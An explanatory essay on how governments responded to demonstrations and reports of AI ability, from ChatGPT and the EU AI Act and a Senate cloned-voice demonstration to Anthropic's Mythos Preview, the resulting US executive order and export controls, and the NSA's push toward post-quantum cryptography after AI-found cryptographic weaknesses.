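The release of ChatGPT may have been a software demonstration that changed a law. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, and anyone with an internet connection could try it. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, includes a chapter on general-purpose AI models. These models, like the ones behind ChatGPT, can do many kinds of task. But European governments were already discussing such rules before ChatGPT's release.

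| Date | What the draft contained on general-purpose AI |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | Nothing specific. The European Commission's proposal based most duties on what a system was for. |
| November 2021 | A short article, mainly saying that a general-purpose system wasn't automatically subject to the law |
| November–December 2022 | Some of the duties for high-risk systems, with the details left for later |
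| June 2023 | Separate duties for the makers of large models, with extra ones for systems that generate text or images |
| December 2023 | Documentation and copyright duties for nearly all such models, and safety testing, incident reports and cybersecurity for the most powerful |

The third row belongs to the period before ChatGPT. Ministers formally adopted that text on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, but their countries' ambassadors had approved it on 18 November.

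Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible for the law, cited ChatGPT in February 2023 when he argued for firm rules, and the European Parliament named it when announcing its position that June. Other things had also changed by then, including the release of the more capable GPT-4 in March. ChatGPT seems to have caused much of the content of the chapter on general-purpose AI. Without it, the Act would probably still have had some rules for such AI, but they would have looked more like the 2022 version.

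European governments still disagreed about regulation after ChatGPT became popular. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for large models with codes of conduct, partly to protect European start-ups. A politician could be very impressed by ChatGPT and conclude that Europe needed to build its own version before regulating anyone.

The final Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. GPT-3, a predecessor of the first ChatGPT model, took about 3 × 10²³, roughly a thirtieth of that. Regulators can apply this threshold before seeing a model do anything, although computing power is only a rough guide to ability.

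### A senator's cloned voice

On 16 May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal opened a US Senate hearing on AI by playing a recording that sounded like him. Software had cloned his voice from his speeches, and ChatGPT had written the words. Blumenthal then asked what would have happened if the fake had endorsed Ukraine's surrender.

The recording showed that software could imitate a politician with hours of recorded speeches. It didn't show how often such fakes fool people or how easily someone could clone a private citizen's voice. Blumenthal chaired the subcommittee and had planned both the hearing and the recording, so the recording can't have persuaded him to take up the subject. Any effect must have been on his colleagues or the public.

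Little legislation followed that would suggest the voice demonstration had influenced lawmakers. In September 2023 Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley proposed that an independent body license the makers of powerful AI models. Their plan had more to do with what OpenAI's Sam Altman had told the hearing about licensing than with voices, and Congress didn't adopt it. That October, other senators published a draft bill against unauthorised copies of people's voices and faces. By then, musicians and actors were campaigning for such a law, and a song with imitations of Drake's and the Weeknd's vocals had already gone viral.

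Regulators responded faster to a real use of voice cloning. On 21 January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Eighteen days later, the FCC ruled that a 1991 law restricting "artificial" voices in automated calls applied to AI voices. The FCC had opened an inquiry into the use of AI in such calls the previous November, so the Biden calls probably sped up the ruling rather than caused it. The commission could act quickly because it already had the legal power, whereas Congress, the audience for Blumenthal's demonstration, would have had to pass a new law.

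### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access only to selected partners, so most lawmakers couldn't have watched the model work.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell still gathered the heads of large banks on the day of the announcement to discuss the danger from Mythos, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). The meeting was easier to arrange because many of the executives were already in Washington, and Bessent and Powell had presumably heard about the model before the public did. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that White House adviser Kevin Hassett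 later confirmed the meeting on television.

In *AI cyber threats*, a letter to business leaders eight days after the announcement, British ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) wrote that AI models were becoming able to do hacking work that used to require rare expertise. They cited the government's AI Security Institute, which had found Mythos "more capable at cyber offence than any model we have previously assessed". According to The Record, the institute also stressed that its tests differed from real attacks in important ways. Ofcom, the communications regulator, linked to the same evaluation in a letter to operators of essential services.

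Binding rules are a harder test than warnings, which a government can issue easily. In the United States, Hassett suggested licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Objections from the industry and from within the White House ended the proposal, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis from CSIS, a Washington think tank. An earlier draft of the order would have given the government access to powerful models 90 days before their release to partners. President Trump cancelled the signing of that draft in May, and the version he signed on 2 June cut the period to 30 days.

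Even those 30 days are voluntary. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs agencies to strengthen their computer defences, set up a clearing house for software flaws and develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. It states that none of this authorises mandatory licensing, and it doesn't mention Mythos.

Mythos probably caused this order, at least in the sense that without the model, Trump wouldn't have signed it when he did. The evidence for this is weak by the citation test, but the timing fits, and CSIS traces the order directly to Mythos. OpenAI soon previewed GPT-5.5 Cyber, which had similar abilities and might have prompted a similar order a little later.

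Analysts disagree about how much Mythos changed the administration's thinking. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in May that the model had softened the administration's "full-speed-ahead" approach, whereas CSIS concluded in June that worries about the model had done very little to change the overall policy. Both can be true if officials took the danger seriously but still thought that the drawbacks of regulation outweighed its benefits. Someone who sees only the weak order might wrongly conclude that officials had underestimated the software.

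Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department issued a much stricter order, requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The directive covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, as Fortune (2026) reported. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the use of export controls on AI models and access to them unprecedented. The department withdrew the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert.

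The security expert Bruce Schneier warned in April that early claims might overstate the threat from Mythos, since earlier AI tools had come with similar warnings. His caution was reasonable because most of the evidence then came from the company selling the model. By December, newer models had broken into a much harder test network, so officials who had prepared for rapid improvement had judged the trend well.

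### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps data secret and proves who sent it. In July 2026 Anthropic published two cryptographic attacks that its researchers found with Mythos Preview, one on a proposed signature scheme and one on a weakened version of the common cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes both in enough detail for other experts to assess them.

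In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that while testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. The companies didn't name the affected algorithms or publish their methods. Outsiders had no demonstration to watch and couldn't read the result.

Three days before that statement, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had urged the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Such computers could solve some of the mathematical problems that protect data today. The companies' public statement came too late to have prompted the call, but their earlier private reports could have. In a statement with two other agencies, the NSA said that American companies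 had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use".

This is a clear citation, but the NSA already had reasons to hurry. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) notes that new equipment for these networks already had to use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. In June, Trump had set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the government's most important systems, and the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) gave quantum computers, not AI, as the reason. The NSA was also asking for a faster switch to its existing post-quantum standards, not for new ones.

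The agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", which may seem hard to square with an immediate change. A rule from the cryptographer Michele Mosca explains how both can be true. Suppose that data must stay secret for *x* years, switching to new encryption takes *y* years, and somebody will be able to break the old encryption in *z* years. There is a problem if

*x* + *y* > *z*

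because an adversary can copy the encrypted data now and read it later. If secrets must last 10 years and the switch takes 4, an attack 20 years away does no harm. If AI brings the attack forward to 12 years from now, everything encrypted in the last two years before the switch is at risk. Finishing the switch in two years instead of four would remove that risk, even though nobody can break anything today.

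So the findings probably sped up a change already under way. A reported pause in AI research on cryptography is better evidence that they influenced officials. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google paused this research at the NSA's request, according to Reuters' anonymous sources in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Anthropic's pause began in October, about two months before the public warning. The NSA is also considering whether to require security clearances for such work and first access to important results. Worry about quantum computers would be a reason to replace old encryption, but not to stop AI companies from studying it.

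This is a serious problem for the idea that officials overlook what they can't see. However, the NSA is an unusual audience because its staff break codes and could probably check a mathematical argument themselves, whereas most legislators would have to rely on someone else's judgment.

The public was in an even worse position. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complains that the government won't tell people which encryption is weak and that the experts who could explain are staying quiet. Soghoian wants officials to brief cryptographers and let them talk. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) reports that outside experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly. Bitcoin, which relies on cryptography, fell sharply. Nobody outside a small group has the measurement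 needed to tell whether investors who sold overreacted or were right.

Secrecy is easier to justify here than in most demonstrations, because publishing the attack could help people use it. Critics reply that secrecy may not work for long. Soghoian told Reuters that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math", because foreign companies can do the same research.

### How officials learn what they can't watch

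Officials learn about software in at least four ways: briefings, government tests, staged demonstrations and using it themselves. Each can mislead them differently.

**Briefings** are the fastest, as the bank meeting on Mythos showed, but the people giving them often have something to gain. A company that describes its model as dangerously good at hacking is also advertising it, and may hope for rules that favor it over its competitors. An intelligence agency has reasons to keep a weakness in foreign encryption secret.

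**Government tests** can correct for some of this. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a new model is a serious hacking threat. The company would announce a threat 90 percent of the time if it were real and 30 percent of the time if it weren't. After the announcement, the chance that the threat is real is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.43

If a government test flags 90 percent of the models that are real threats and 5 percent of those that aren't, a positive result raises the chance that a model is a threat to about 93 percent. The official can be that confident without having seen the model do anything. These figures are made up, but they show why the British ministers' letter, which relied on the AI Security Institute's test, had a stronger basis than if it had relied on Anthropic's claims alone.

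Tests also have limits, since test networks may lack active defenders and companies may restrict what testers can see. Most large American developers had already agreed to let the Commerce Department test models before release, according to CSIS, so the June order mainly extended an existing practice to more agencies.

Staged demonstrations, such as Blumenthal's recording, make an ability easy to grasp, but the audience sees only what the presenter chose to show. They work best for software that imitates people. Playing a cloned voice takes a few seconds, but an audience watching a program search a browser for a flaw would see text scroll past.

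Personal use of AI became much more common with ChatGPT. In January 2023 Representative Ted Lieu, who later co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced a resolution that ChatGPT had written from his prompt. He could judge the result because he knew what a resolution should look like, but the experience would have taught him little about AI's abilities in hacking or cryptography. Ordinary users couldn't try the later Mythos model.

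One experiment came fairly close to measuring whether information changes officials' minds. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff (2023) worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislators about AI policy. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information, and others, for comparison, gave plain information about the think tank. Stories attracted at least as much engagement as expert information, even though the subject was technical.

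That result suggests that a vivid case can get a legislator's attention. But the researchers measured engagement, such as clicks on links, rather than belief that AI is powerful, and the emails did not include a demonstration. To measure a change in belief, researchers could ask legislative staff to estimate how often a model succeeds at a task with a known success rate. They could then show half the staff the model at work and the other half a written summary of test results, and ask again. If the summary worked just as well, software's lack of a body would be a smaller handicap than it seems.

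### Comparing the responses with those to robots

Officials have not been consistently slower to respond to software.

| Event | Response | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Google reveals its self-driving cars, October 2010 | Nevada passes a law | 8 months |
| A video shows New York's police robot dog, February 2021 | The police end the lease | 2 months |
| Researchers report a possible back door in robot dogs, April 2025 | The US bans imports of new foreign-made robots | 15 months |
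| OpenAI releases ChatGPT, November 2022 | EU negotiators agree on the AI Act | 12 months |
| A fake Biden phones voters, January 2024 | The FCC restricts AI voices in automated calls | 18 days |
| Anthropic announces Mythos Preview, April 2026 | British ministers write to businesses | 8 days |
| Anthropic announces Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Trump signs an executive order | 8 weeks |

The times aren't directly comparable, because a letter takes less work than a law and the EU was amending an existing draft. The cases also aren't a random sample. Software whose dangers officials never noticed would produce no response and wouldn't appear in the table, so the table can't show how often officials miss dangers.

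The responses differ more in content than in speed. American officials banned whole categories of new foreign robots but mostly asked AI developers to cooperate voluntarily. This difference no longer appears to support the fear-of-bodies hypothesis once products are separated by country of origin.

| | Foreign | American |
|---|---|---|
| **Robots** | The FCC bans new models | Exempt from the ban if enough of their parts are American |
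| **Software** | The government bans Kaspersky's antivirus program | AI developers mostly follow voluntary arrangements |

In these examples, whether a product is foreign predicts its treatment better than whether it has a body. American AI companies also have easier access to the White House than Chinese robot makers do, as the cancelled signing in May showed. A fairer test would compare robots and AI models from the same country that are similarly dangerous, but matching them on danger would be difficult.

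The kind of official matters too. Ministers, agencies and the president produced all the responses to Mythos and the cryptography findings described here. They could call on specialists and often had legal powers they could use at once. A bill needs votes from a majority of legislators, most of whom have never read a security evaluation. With robots, too, the FCC banned the imports while the GUARD Act was still pending in Congress.

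The export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the main exception to the pattern of leniency towards American software. Commerce used a binding power against an American company over models with no bodies, and it acted faster than the government did in banning foreign robots after the first back-door report. But it withdrew the order after 18 days.
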